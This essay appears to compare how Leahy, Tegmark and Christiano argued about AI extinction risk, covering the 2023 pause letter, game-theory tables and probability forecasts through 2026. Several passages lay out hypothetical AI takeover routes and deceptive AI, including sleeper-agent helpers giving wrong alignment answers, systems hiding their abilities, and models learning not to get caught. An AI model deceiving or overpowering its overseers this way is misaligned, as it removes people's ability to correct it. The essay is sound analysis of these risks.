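Greenberg asked for a scenario in which a system nobody turns off ends up killing everyone. Leahy was reluctant, because critics pick out one detail they don't believe and then dismiss the whole risk, which he called "futurist whack-a-mole". Instead, he asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand tireless, merciless copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all told to maximise money. Greenberg broke the story into stages, asking whether the copies could make a billion dollars, whether they could use it to make 100,000 more copies, and whether those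 could build a drone army. He found each stage plausible, and Leahy liked the method.

But a story made of plausible stages can still be unlikely. If each of Greenberg's three had a 70% chance, the whole sequence would have about a 34% chance. Leahy defended his case by saying that the drone army was only one of many routes, including a synthetic pathogen or driving everyone mad through social media. He also used the same chess comparison as Yudkowsky, with the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen in place of Stockfish. That is a fair reply if the AI is as far ahead of humanity as Carlsen is of an ordinary player, but a sceptic doubts that it would be.

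Leahy had a milder story for officials, which he called the "minimum viable catastrophe". In the 26 January episode he argued that society copes well with small shocks but badly with big ones, and that it relies on most people being decent and most of the others being incompetent. He gave the example of someone who put poison in bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in shops. Nobody seemed to have thought of it before, but dozens of copycat attacks followed. He then imagined a hostile intelligence service with a hundred perfectly loyal sociopaths as clever as von Neumann, and said that everyone in security he had asked about this admitted they had no defence. He himself mainly expected that companies would keep scaling up their systems and everything would look normal, "and then something weird happens". He said this version didn't work as well on government officials.

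### Too early or too late

On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg raised the objection that people are always predicting the end of the world and it hasn't ended. Leahy replied that newspapers had dismissed flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew, and that the only way to judge a technology was to look at it. He argued that anyone who dismisses a prediction because earlier ones failed is certain to be wrong the one time it comes true. When Greenberg said, "You'll be right a lot before that," Leahy agreed that "you'll be right a lot until it actually matters."

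Both of them were right, but this doesn't settle much, because any false prophet could have told the same story about the Wright brothers. Leahy's case has to rest on the technical evidence. He had argued well that nobody could control these systems reliably, but had mostly asserted, without arguing for it, that they would soon be deadly.

Greenberg also objected that AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that people would then act. Leahy began badly by saying that it was "pretty sociopathic to hope for people to die", which Greenberg hadn't done, but the rest of his answer was better. He said that Covid had killed a great many people after 20 years of warnings about pandemics, and governments had still reacted too late. He also said that researchers kept raising their standard for what counts as AGI. He thought that if someone had described GPT-4 to AI researchers 20 years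 earlier, 99% of them would have called it AGI.

Leahy summed up the case for urgency by saying that there are only two times to react to an exponential, "too early or too late". Something that doubles at regular intervals looks small until shortly before it is overwhelming, so anyone who waits until everyone is convinced has waited too long. This is a strong argument for acting on incomplete evidence if the thing really is growing exponentially and really is dangerous, but both of those claims need separate evidence.

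### Ants, drunk drivers and the listener

Leahy explained nearly everything by comparing it to something familiar, and the comparisons vary in quality. Greenberg asked why an AI would pursue a goal without limit when people don't. Leahy pointed to speedrunners, who spend years shaving seconds off their video game times, and said that AI systems would be more like them because developers train for high scores. Greenberg answered that an Olympic athlete wouldn't destroy the world to win a race. Leahy asked whether the athlete would trample an ants' nest for a gold medal, and Greenberg said, "Of course." The exchange vividly illustrates how a machine could kill people without hating them, but it doesn't establish that a machine would regard people as ants. Leahy conceded that a "lazy AI" without such ambitions was possible, but he thought nobody was building one.

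Leahy got one comparison wrong. He told Future of Life Institute listeners that, days before the first atomic test, the scientists at Los Alamos still saw a 30% chance of setting fire to the atmosphere and went ahead anyway. In fact, they had done the calculations and judged it practically impossible. The error matters because he used the story to show how readily people gamble with everyone's lives.

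Leahy used his strongest moral language about the companies. On Clearer Thinking he said that anyone who believed their work had a 10 or 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and carried on, should have their keys taken away: "You're drunk, no driving for you." That figure is much lower than his own pessimism would suggest. It matches the one Christiano gave on Bankless for a deadly takeover, so a listener could reject Leahy's near-certainty and still accept his conclusion. To individuals who said that competitive incentives forced them to build AGI, he replied, "you can just not do it." In October he co-wrote an essay on candour, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*.

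When Greenberg asked how a non-expert could help, Leahy first asked people to take the danger seriously and say so aloud. He argued that a politician who is privately convinced won't act until he knows that voters are worried and that they know he knows it. Leahy therefore wanted listeners to talk to friends and send their representatives "an angry email". He added that people with technical skills could work on safety and that wealthy people could fund it.

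This was a change from January, when he had been "very skeptical" about governments trying to slow AGI down, because he expected them to do it incompetently and thought a few laboratories would be easier to coordinate. He wanted governments to fund research instead, with the US defence research agency DARPA putting in perhaps $10 billion. By June he was saying that slowing AGI down was exactly what governments were for and that they should "just shut this shit down". He had found officials more willing to talk, and the public more worried, than he expected.

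### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture's own proposal was cognitive emulation, or CoEm. Leahy had discussed it at length in the 13 April Future of Life Institute episode, and on Clearer Thinking he introduced it as a plan for systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". Greenberg said he didn't understand this, since even an old chess computer is superhuman at chess. Leahy withdrew the phrase and instead described a system that solves problems the way humans do.

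Someone who can't program and asks GPT-4 for a piece of software has no way to tell whether the code does what they wanted. They can ask GPT-4 for an explanation, but if they delete it and ask again they may get a different one, because the explanation need not have anything to do with how the model produced the code. A CoEm system would provide the code with a record of the reasoning that actually led to it. The user could ask what fact or inference any step rested on, and keep tracing the reasoning back from there. The system would be a large program made of many parts, some of them neural networks.

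Leahy thought this was possible because human science already works this way. He didn't know how his computer worked, but an unbroken chain of people did, and in principle he could ask each of them and check. Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain. Leahy largely agreed, and said language models would have to supply the hunches. But he thought people overrated lone genius, and that most science happens on paper and between people, in words simple enough to pass on. This makes the plan coherent but doesn't show that it would work, and Leahy said he wasn't 100% confident either. If the individual steps come from language models, users can inspect what passes between the steps but not what happens inside them.

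Leahy warned of extinction and also described his company's research, CoEm, but he did little to promote it. He said that CoEm was not a solution to alignment, and that he didn't know how to build an aligned system or even where to start. If asked to shoot its user in the foot, he said, an aligned system would refuse and bring flowers, while a CoEm system would take off the whole leg. He warned that anyone who put a CoEm system in an AutoGPT-style loop and told it to invent nanotechnology would die. It would therefore need the kind of security that protects state secrets, he said, and its makers should have stopped publishing years ago. He thought that CoEm, used carefully, might speed up the research needed to solve alignment properly, but in April he had told Future of Life Institute listeners that he didn't expect it to work in time.

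So the proposal fits his alarm, but it depends on the slowdown he was asking for. He expected that removing the safeguards from such a system would often make it more powerful, so if Conjecture succeeded, thieves, rivals and its own investors would have reason to misuse what it had built.

### On Yudkowsky and Christiano

In the 20 April episode, Docker described both men's research as one programme. Leahy said they would "scream" at being put in the same bucket, and then spoke more carefully than at almost any other point that year. He said everyone he knew got Christiano's views wrong, including people who knew Christiano well, so he would offer only a "straw man" of each man's position.

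Leahy understood Christiano to be working on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a neural network to reveal what it really believes even if it is trying to deceive people. Leahy thought this was too hard. He recalled that Christiano's p(doom) was about 30% and called him "too optimistic about many things", but admitted that Christiano had good counterarguments whenever he raised this. The 30% falls between the probabilities Christiano published that month for takeover and for an irreversibly bad future.

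Leahy was warmer about Yudkowsky's institute, which had tried to work out mathematically what an agent is and what it would mean for one to be aligned. He thought its critics were unfair, since a few underfunded people had made some bets that failed, which is normal in science. He would probably do similar work himself if he had 50 years, but he didn't think he did, so CoEm was a compromise between full mathematical proof and an entirely opaque network.

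### Bach and Hotz

Docker and Greenberg mostly wanted to understand Leahy, but two guests on the YouTube show Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) wanted to argue with him, and he treated them quite differently.

In June, Leahy met the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who called the arrival of AGI one of the most exciting developments in the history of science. Bach thought that global control of AI was unrealistic and that people and AGI might come to share a purpose. Leahy answered in personal terms. According to the quotations posted under MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023), he said, "I don't want my mom to die," and then said the same of himself, the host and Bach. If Bach really believed that people couldn't steer the future, he said, then "we are fucked" and Bach should go and spend time with his family. Another of Leahy's lines, "if you don't do that, you die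 Joscha. You die", got its own chapter in a later interview with Bach, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*.

Some viewers disliked this. One called Leahy "annoying and standoffish" and complained that he brushed questions aside, though another enjoyed both his style and Bach's. Leahy ended by agreeing with Bach about the goal. He said that living alongside a "beautiful nice AGI" would be awesome, but that it wouldn't happen by default.

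In August he debated George Hotz, a programmer famous for unlocking the iPhone. The host introduced them like boxers and said he hoped for carnage. Hotz opened by agreeing that humanity was "super, super fucked", and Leahy joked that it had been a short fight. For most of the next 90 minutes Leahy was patient, asking Hotz to elaborate and granting many of his points. Hotz feared a small group with a superintelligence more than he feared superintelligence itself, and wanted everyone to have the technology. Leahy agreed that misuse could be even worse than an AI that ignored people, but he didn't expect anyone to manage to control such a system.

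Hotz and Bach both challenged Leahy hard, so challenge alone doesn't explain the difference. Hotz accepted that AI was dangerous and disputed what to do about it. Leahy and Bach argued about whether the survival of particular people should take priority over the wider development of intelligence in the universe. Leahy had no patience for that question in friendly company either. When Greenberg mentioned people who think it might be for the best if AI replaced humanity, Leahy's true answer was "Fuck off," which he gave after a practical answer and a sympathetic one.

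Leahy conceded factual points to Hotz as readily as he had to Greenberg. Hotz asked whether he expected a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump to superintelligence. Leahy called it unlikely and said, "I don't know, but I can't rule it out." He thought it could happen if some undiscovered algorithm needed no more computing power than a phone has. Hotz replied that discoveries take years to put into practice. Leahy responded that with all of humanity at stake, people should at least take a few years to understand what they were dealing with. Near the end, he told Hotz that anyone who could explain how to make an AI care about people would have solved the problem. Hotz said he would be nice to the AI, treat it as an equal and hope for the best.

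## Max Tegmark: the public case for a pause

Tegmark helped organise the pause letter, and Leahy was one of the first people to sign it. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565. Christiano and Leahy used their interviews mainly to explain their views on AI, but Tegmark also used his to defend the letter's call for a pause.

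Tegmark's interview with Fridman came out on 13 April, when the letter had been in the news for two weeks, but they apparently recorded it a few hours before the letter became public. Tegmark mentions a New York Times essay from 24 March as recent, which fits that date. So he was guessing which objections people would raise, and he didn't yet know whether anyone would pay attention.

### What the letter asked for

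The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange this quickly.

During the pause, the companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit them. The rules would have to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate could continue. Developers would also help governments set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make companies liable for harm, and pay for safety research.

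The signatories gave two main reasons. The first was that companies were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. The second was that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to fill the news with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, build minds that might replace people or risk losing control of civilisation. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied that this point had come.

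Parts of the request were vague. The letter contains no test for whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4, so a company could have argued that its next model didn't count. It was also unclear whether the pause would end after six months or only once companies had met the standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Because nobody understands these systems, meeting that standard could have taken years.

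The letter doesn't mention human extinction by name or give any probabilities, so people with different worries could sign it. In answers published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (2023) accepted that not all the signatories fully agreed with it, and admitted that the letter had got out early and that people had maliciously added false names. The letter cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, those four researchers still complained publicly that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future minds and drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing.

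### Why he wanted more time

Tegmark told Fridman that humanity was in a "wisdom race" between the growing power of AI and the wisdom with which people manage it. He had hoped to win it by speeding up the wisdom rather than slowing down AI, but by 2023 this wasn't working. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a clip from the interview, he says AI's abilities had grown faster than many people expected, while policy and technical safety research had moved more slowly. Much of the safety research had relied on the expectation that language models would hit a limit and developers would need a kind of AI that people could understand better, and that might even be able to prove itself safe.

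Tegmark had a technical reason for thinking the limit was not close. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *The Case for Halting AI Development*, he was struck by how much GPT-4 could do with a very simple design, in which information flows only one way through the network. Researchers studying the insides of such networks had also found that they stored facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, very inefficiently. He concluded that a few small fixes might improve them greatly. He compared this to flight, where people built aeroplanes long before they could build a mechanical bird.

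The comparison shows that developers might reach human-level AI without understanding the brain, but it doesn't show that they were close to doing so. A better way of storing facts might only make the same model cheaper to run. Tegmark was more convincing about the safety researchers, because he admitted that his own side's plan had relied on a forecast that now looked wrong.

He also thought companies had already ignored the obvious precautions. Researchers had warned them not to teach AI to write code, connect it to the internet or let it learn how to manipulate people. "Oops, we've done that," he said. His example of manipulation was social media, where recommendation algorithms had learned that making people angry keeps them looking at their phones.

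Tegmark worried about AI that can write code because it can help build its successor. If coding assistants made programmers five times faster, he reasoned, the next generation of AI would arrive in a fifth of the time. That estimate is too simple, because companies also have to wait for chips and training runs. But development could still speed up considerably, and he wanted something like the controls that stop a nuclear reactor from running away.

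### A race nobody can leave alone

Tegmark thought the heads of the AI companies were idealistic people, and he noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had acknowledged great risks. He said they carried on because of "Moloch", a name the blogger Scott Alexander had popularized for competition that drives everyone to act in ways that leave them all worse off. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains by catching more, until there are no fish left. An executive who slowed down alone would lose ground to rivals, and shareholders could appoint someone else. Tegmark argued that public pressure on the whole industry would allow all the companies to stop together.

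The numbers in the following illustration are invented and are not Tegmark's. Two companies, A and B, can each pause or keep training. A company does best if it trains while its rival pauses, because it takes the market. The third column counts only money. The last column adds a 20% chance of a disaster whenever at least one company trains. In a disaster, each company loses 10 points and any profit.

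| A | B | A's result, money only | A's average result with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Trains | Pauses | 4 | 1.2 |
| Pauses | Trains | 0 | −2 |
| Trains | Trains | 1 | −1.2 |

If only money counts, A should train no matter what B does, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. B reasons the same way, so both train and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had paused.

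With the risk included, A does better to pause if B pauses, since 3 is better than 1.2. But if B trains, A does better to train too, because the danger exists either way and A would at least get the revenue. Two such companies could stay in the race indefinitely even though both would prefer to stop, and each could truthfully say it was waiting for the other.

The executives Tegmark described seem to see the result in the last column. He thought their shareholders would see only the money because they didn't understand how powerful the technology was. The letter therefore had to convince people of the danger as well as call for a public, verifiable pause, which would assure each company that the others had stopped. In this example, a company that puts the chance of disaster below about 7% gains by training even if its rival pauses. The real industry has many companies, and a single one that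 dismisses the risk could bring the others back into the race.

### Parables, proofs and blame

Tegmark said that people do good or harm mainly because of their situations, and that nobody is born with an "evil gene". Leahy had told people who blamed competition for their work on AGI that they could simply not do it. Tegmark's view is easier for the head of an AI lab to accept, because it lets them support a pause without admitting wrongdoing. It may also be too generous, since companies help create the incentives they face. Tegmark himself complained that technology companies had lobbied to keep their models out of the European Union's AI Act.

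His most memorable argument was a story about Neanderthals who have advanced biotechnology and decide to create *Homo sapiens*. They expect the new species to help them fight off predators and improve their caves. An elder worries that the newcomers will outsmart them, but the others call him a scaremonger, say the humans will be grateful to their creators, and point out how cute and harmless the first two babies are. Tegmark said GPT-4 was one of those babies. He was afraid of what it would grow into rather than of GPT-4 itself.

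The story is a quick way to explain why a harmless model might still be a reason to worry. But it is persuasive because listeners know what happened to the Neanderthals, and *Homo sapiens* was an evolved species that competed with them for the same land and food. Earlier in the interview, Tegmark had said AI would be far more alien than any animal because it did not come from Darwinian competition, so it need not fear death or care about preserving itself. A sceptic could use that point against the parable. His account of how AI might kill everyone avoids this problem because it doesn't require a rival species. People have driven many animals extinct just by using their habitats for something else, and an AI might do the same to people while pursuing some other goal.

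Tegmark described a colleague's mathematical proof that pursuing one goal for long enough makes things worse, and illustrated it with a journey. A walker sets off for a town 100 kilometres away, but 5 degrees off course. At first every step brings her closer. She passes about 9 kilometres from the town, and after that every step takes her further away. Tegmark thought that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would behave like this, and that capitalism already did. In his view, it had made life better for a long time, but then companies became powerful enough to damage the environment and influence their own regulators. One remedy he liked came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants AI systems to stay uncertain about their goals and keep asking people whether they are going the right way.

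Tegmark also made a bolder proposal, that computers should run a powerful AI only if it came with a proof that it would do what people wanted. A mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, so a short program can verify one that no person could have written. He knew Yudkowsky's objection that a superintelligence could lie, and answered that nobody can deceive a proof checker, because it is only a piece of code. That is a good answer, but somebody would first have to write down "what people want" precisely enough to prove things about it, which is a large part of the alignment problem. Listeners may not notice that Tegmark's training, which gives him real authority on checking proofs, doesn't help much in deciding what to prove.

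Tegmark was more hopeful than Yudkowsky or Leahy. In the clip he says he is "quite confident" that people can build AI safely and enjoy all its benefits, though not at the current speed. He told Fridman that convincing yourself you've lost is dangerous because it stops you from trying, and that people need to hear about a good future before they will fight for one. His call for a pause depended on this hope, because a pause is worthwhile only if people can do something useful with the time.

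### Odds and dates

Tegmark did not give Fridman a probability of disaster. According to Video Highlight's summary, he shared Yudkowsky's view that there was a large chance humans wouldn't survive, and was sad about it, especially because he had a young child. "Large" could mean 20% or 90%, so the summary doesn't show whether he was more worried than Christiano. In an essay for TIME in late April, Tegmark compared AI to an approaching asteroid that half of astronomers thought had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. That figure came from a survey of AI researchers, not from his own estimate.

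He was equally vague about timing. He thought people would meet an alien intelligence "quite soon", because they were about to build it themselves, but he didn't name a year, which made his forecast hard to test. This vagueness matters less for his call for a pause, since someone who thinks the risk is 10% can support a pause as readily as someone who thinks it is 90%, provided that it would work.

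### Six months, China and enforcement

Critics doubted the letter would work, and many said six months was too short. Tegmark didn't expect anyone to solve alignment in that time. He thought experts outside the companies already had plenty of good ideas for safety rules, that they could agree on them quickly, and that politicians would then find them fairly easy to adopt. Companies could then go back to competing, knowing their rivals had to follow the same rules.

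That argument is a reasonable defence of six months for writing rules, but not for making them law. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the EU was still negotiating it when the letter came out. A pause that ended without binding rules might also have gained little time, since Christiano expected companies to make up much of any delay afterwards.

Tegmark responded to the objection that China would not stop by calling the competition a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, since it doesn't matter who builds the system first if nobody can control it. He added that the Chinese government had its own reasons to fear losing control, and mentioned that it had jailed a scientist for crossing a line in human biology. The scientist appears to be He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos and went to prison in 2019.

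The first part of this reply is sound if Tegmark is right about control and the Chinese government agrees with him. A government that thinks the danger is small has good reason to continue, like the company with the 7% estimate. The scientist's case is weak evidence because he was one researcher whose work embarrassed the country and offered it no military advantage, whereas AI could make China richer and strengthen its army.

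The third objection was that nobody could enforce a pause. The letter asked for government oversight of the large pools of computing power that companies need for training, but that oversight did not yet exist. Tegmark relied more on precedent. Biologists had agreed to stop some genetic experiments in the 1970s, and the letter's notes list human cloning and eugenics among the things society has halted. These examples show that scientists can hold back from dangerous work, but few companies stood to make billions from human cloning, and Tegmark himself argued that profit made it so hard for AI companies to stop. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

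### From a pause to a prohibition

No pause followed. In June, Tegmark argued at the Munk Debate in Toronto that AI posed an existential threat. By September he was putting safety standards first. The Decoder reported that he told the Guardian that agreeing on them would "naturally cause the pause", since companies that could not meet them would have to wait. This is closer to the conditional commitments Christiano wanted from companies, although Tegmark wanted governments involved. He still paired warnings with optimism. Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'* quotes him telling the Guardian that standards would turn the race to the bottom into a "race to the top" and that AI offered "many incredible benefits". In an interview with The Lever, he said that with the right precautions AI could cure disease and end poverty.

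Tegmark has presented AI risk in much the same way since then. The NonZero Newsletter (2025) lists "AI as a species not a technology" and loss of control as topics of a conversation he recorded with the writer Robert Wright in April 2025. That June, in an interview described in Metacast's *Max Tegmark on AI Superintelligence* (2025), he said people were "much closer" to working out how to build such systems than how to control them. The interview's title includes the phrase "alien species", which is similar to the image he used with Fridman two years earlier.

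He has since given a number, which the Guardian reported in May 2025 as a 90% chance that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This is more precise than his "large chance", but it doesn't show what he would have said in 2023, and it applies only if the race continues.

The request has changed more. The institute now wants to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support for going ahead. Tegmark defended this position against the policy analyst Dean Ball in the debate published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. They discussed whether AI should have a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a drug is safe before they sell it. Ball put more weight on experimentation, competition and the practical difficulties of a ban.

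The new request is narrower than the letter because it covers only superintelligence, rather than every system more powerful than GPT-4. It also has no fixed end date, so nobody can object that it is too short. But the objections about China and enforcement are harder to answer, because governments would have to maintain a ban for as long as scientists and the public remained unconvinced.

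## Forecast differences: how likely, how soon and how hard

In 2023 Leahy expected to die because of AI, Tegmark saw a large chance that humanity wouldn't survive it, and Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. They may have sounded different simply because they believed different things. An overall probability combines answers to at least three questions: how soon dangerous AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, and how well companies and governments will respond. Two people can therefore agree on the total while disagreeing about all three, as Ruth and Omar do in this invented example.

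| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI arrives by 2040 | 90% | 45% |
| If it does, alignment is too hard for companies to solve in the ordinary course of business | 30% | 80% |
| If both are true, institutions fail to prevent a disaster | 80% | 60% |
| Disaster (the three multiplied together) | 22% | 22% |

If dangerous AI arrived tomorrow, Ruth's estimate would rise to 24% and Omar's to 48%. If researchers instead showed that alignment was hard, and Ruth and Omar kept the same expected dates, Ruth's estimate would rise to 72% and Omar's only to 27%.

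In the comments under Christiano's April 2023 post, one reader wrote down his own estimates and found that many were close to Christiano's, though he was more sceptical that humanity could ruin its future without an AI takeover. He guessed that the estimates were similar mostly because such numbers convey little. Another reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90%, had assumed that Christiano's figure was nearer 20% than 50%, and found that they disagreed less than expected.

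### 50% or 95%

The reader who gave a figure of at least 95% was estimating the chance of disaster if governance was absent or mostly ineffective. He put it that high because building powerful AI looked easier than aligning it. He treated the chance that governments and companies would react well enough to prevent disaster as a separate part of p(doom), and wouldn't give a number for it. He counted Covid and the race between AI companies as evidence against a good enough response, and some of the reactions to the pause letter as slight evidence for one.

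Christiano gave his answer of about 50% for worlds in which nobody tried to avoid a takeover. He imagined developers selling AI to police forces and armies, which would use it to enforce the law and win wars, while governments did not pass many new laws against AI. Some of those worlds turn out fine because alignment is easy enough for companies to solve while trying to make a good product.

The reader then clarified that his 95% was for worlds in which whatever people tried fell short of the actual risk. For example, even very strict regulation might fall short if a small team could secretly build a superintelligence in a few months on a handful of chips. This condition excludes every world in which alignment is easy, since modest efforts would be enough there. It also makes the 95% almost true by definition, because only luck can prevent a disaster once efforts have fallen short.

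The two figures could both be right. Suppose disaster is 95% likely if alignment is hard and nobody does anything about it, and there is no takeover if alignment is easy. Someone who thinks there is a 53% chance that alignment is hard would then arrive at Christiano's 50%.

They disagreed mainly about whether alignment is hard. Christiano said he didn't know whether AI systems would learn to behave well only in order to deceive the people training them, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones, or how much intellectual work AI would do before it was able to take over. He had equally little sympathy for people who were confident that the risk was real and hard to fix and for people who were confident that it wasn't. His uncertainty is a reasonable response to the evidence he described, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 50% over one of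 20% or 80%.

Yudkowsky's institute also makes its forecast conditional. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it.

### Gradual progress and early failures

Christiano had already compared his views with Yudkowsky's in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, and that this might look like an abrupt coup. He also expected progress to be gradual but still fast, with AI going from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, or possibly months.

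Christiano expected no sudden jump in AI abilities. As he understood it, Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself extremely fast before it was better than people at much else, and then to defeat them with a technology such as nanotechnology. Christiano thought AI would improve itself gradually, by doing research much as human researchers do. In his view, by the time one system could build nanotechnology, slightly weaker ones would already have killed people "in more boring ways" or sped up human research enormously. He doubted that an AI could hide its abilities throughout this period, because developers train systems to do impressive things and the training would weed out any that held back.

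This matters because gradual progress would produce AI systems that are clever enough to help with alignment but too weak to take over. Scott Alexander based his optimism on such systems in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought AI that could help prevent a catastrophe would arrive before AI that could cause one by itself. He still put the chance of disaster at about 33%, because some of the helpers might be "sleeper agents" that behaved well while waiting for an opportunity. Asked to solve alignment, they would give a convincing but wrong answer. If that is right, gradual progress would still give people more time, but they couldn't trust the help these systems offered.

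The two men also disagreed about how much people could learn from failures. Christiano accepted that the first attempt to align an AI capable of taking over has to succeed, but he rejected the claim that earlier failures teach nothing. He argued that researchers could build small models of the ways alignment goes wrong and could study deception before any system was good at it. He worried that nothing would force them to, because companies could build valuable products without solving alignment and might carry on until it was too late. He concluded that this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

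Christiano said Yudkowsky was confident that alignment is hard largely because his own institute had failed to solve it. Christiano thought this was weak evidence, since society had spent so little effort on the problem. He also disliked the comparison between training an AI and natural selection, which produced humans who don't pursue its "goal" of spreading their genes. He said animal breeding was a better comparison because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, but might not be if their abilities went far beyond that range. A pessimist could reply that a superintelligence's abilities would be far beyond it. Christiano admitted that he had stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so the essay is better at showing where Yudkowsky was overconfident than at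 showing that he was wrong.

### Leahy and Tegmark

Leahy thought a sudden jump to superintelligence was unlikely, which put him closer to Christiano on the speed of progress than his tone suggests. He was closer to Yudkowsky on early failures. Punishing a chatbot for making threats may only teach it not to get caught, so correcting the failures people can see might teach a system to hide the rest.

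Leahy's dates were not very different from Christiano's either. Leahy gave a 30% chance of AGI within four or five years, while Christiano's forecasts implied at least a 15% chance of human-level AI by about 2027. They used different definitions, but even at face value their estimates differ by at most a factor of two, which hardly explains how differently they sounded.

Leahy's opinion of governments was not much lower than Christiano's. Christiano wrote in 2022 that three years earlier he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and that Covid had lowered his confidence. Leahy drew the same lesson from Covid.

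Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether anyone could solve alignment in the time available. Leahy said that he would probably work on a mathematical solution if he had 50 years, so for him, unlike for Ruth and Omar, difficulty and timing were almost the same question. Christiano and Leahy also treated ignorance differently. Christiano didn't know how hard the problem was, so he divided his odds among the possibilities, whereas Leahy thought that building something nobody understood would go badly by default.

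Tegmark expected AI to speed up its own development by making programmers faster, which is gradual in Christiano's sense. However, his story about the walker who sets off slightly in the wrong direction gives a reason to doubt that people will learn enough from early failures, because she sees no sign of her mistake for most of the journey. That doubt is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But Tegmark's pessimism came mostly from the speed of development and the competition between companies, so he could agree with Yudkowsky about the odds and still sound hopeful.

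### Christiano's forecasts in 2026

Christiano's later forecasts are a better test of whether his manner changed with his beliefs, because his beliefs did change. When he joined OpenAI's board on 9 September 2026, he estimated the risk, over the next one and three years, of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He gave new figures two months later, during three public lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, 2026, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*), and then in a second interview with Patel, published on 16 November.

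| Date | What the figure is for | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| September | Loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | AI development continues as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
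| 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow down | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

These figures cover different events or rest on different assumptions, so they don't show one estimate rising steadily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may mean when they talk about AI timelines, from the development of a system with a particular ability to the death of every human being. The one-in-three figure is for the arrival of a technology that people might still control. The coin flip can't be compared directly with September's 15%, because the 15% already allows for the possibility that companies or governments slow AI down. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano hoped governments would do so but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

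The two remaining figures, 4% and about 10%, are both for the next year and for roughly the same outcome, and neither has a condition attached. They don't necessarily show that the estimated risk more than doubled in ten weeks, because Christiano said only that the risk was more like 10% than 1%. In terms of ratios, that is already true of 4%, which is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

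He had probably become more worried, because he had new evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and METR's recent finding about the speed of progress at Anthropic. The two percentages make the size of the change look much more certain than it is.

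The rise in his estimate since 2023 is clearer. He gave a 15% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030, and a 22% chance of an AI takeover. Multiplying the two gives about a 3% chance of a takeover by 2030. This crude figure is probably too low, because AI might take over before it could build a Dyson sphere, and an early arrival would leave less time to prepare. But in September 2026 he gave a 15% chance of a takeover by September 2029. Even if his real estimate in 2023 was 6%, it had more than doubled.

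Most of this comes from timing. In his September statement he wrote that fully automating AI research might take from several months to several years. Within six months of full automation, he thought, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented, and the result would be superintelligence. The mechanism is the one Christiano described in 2022, with AI systems doing research in place of people, though the forecast sounds like Yudkowsky's sudden jump. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the dates.

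Christiano also seems to have become more pessimistic about alignment itself. His 50% in 2023 assumed no effort to prevent a takeover and set no deadline. The even odds he gave in 2026 cover only three years, and he wasn't certain that superintelligence would arrive in that time, so he must have thought a takeover more likely than not if it did. The newer estimate is also more pessimistic because a company developing AI as fast as possible can still take some precautions, whereas the older one assumed none. In September he wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. He had also seen AI systems misbehave in ways that had once been only theoretical.

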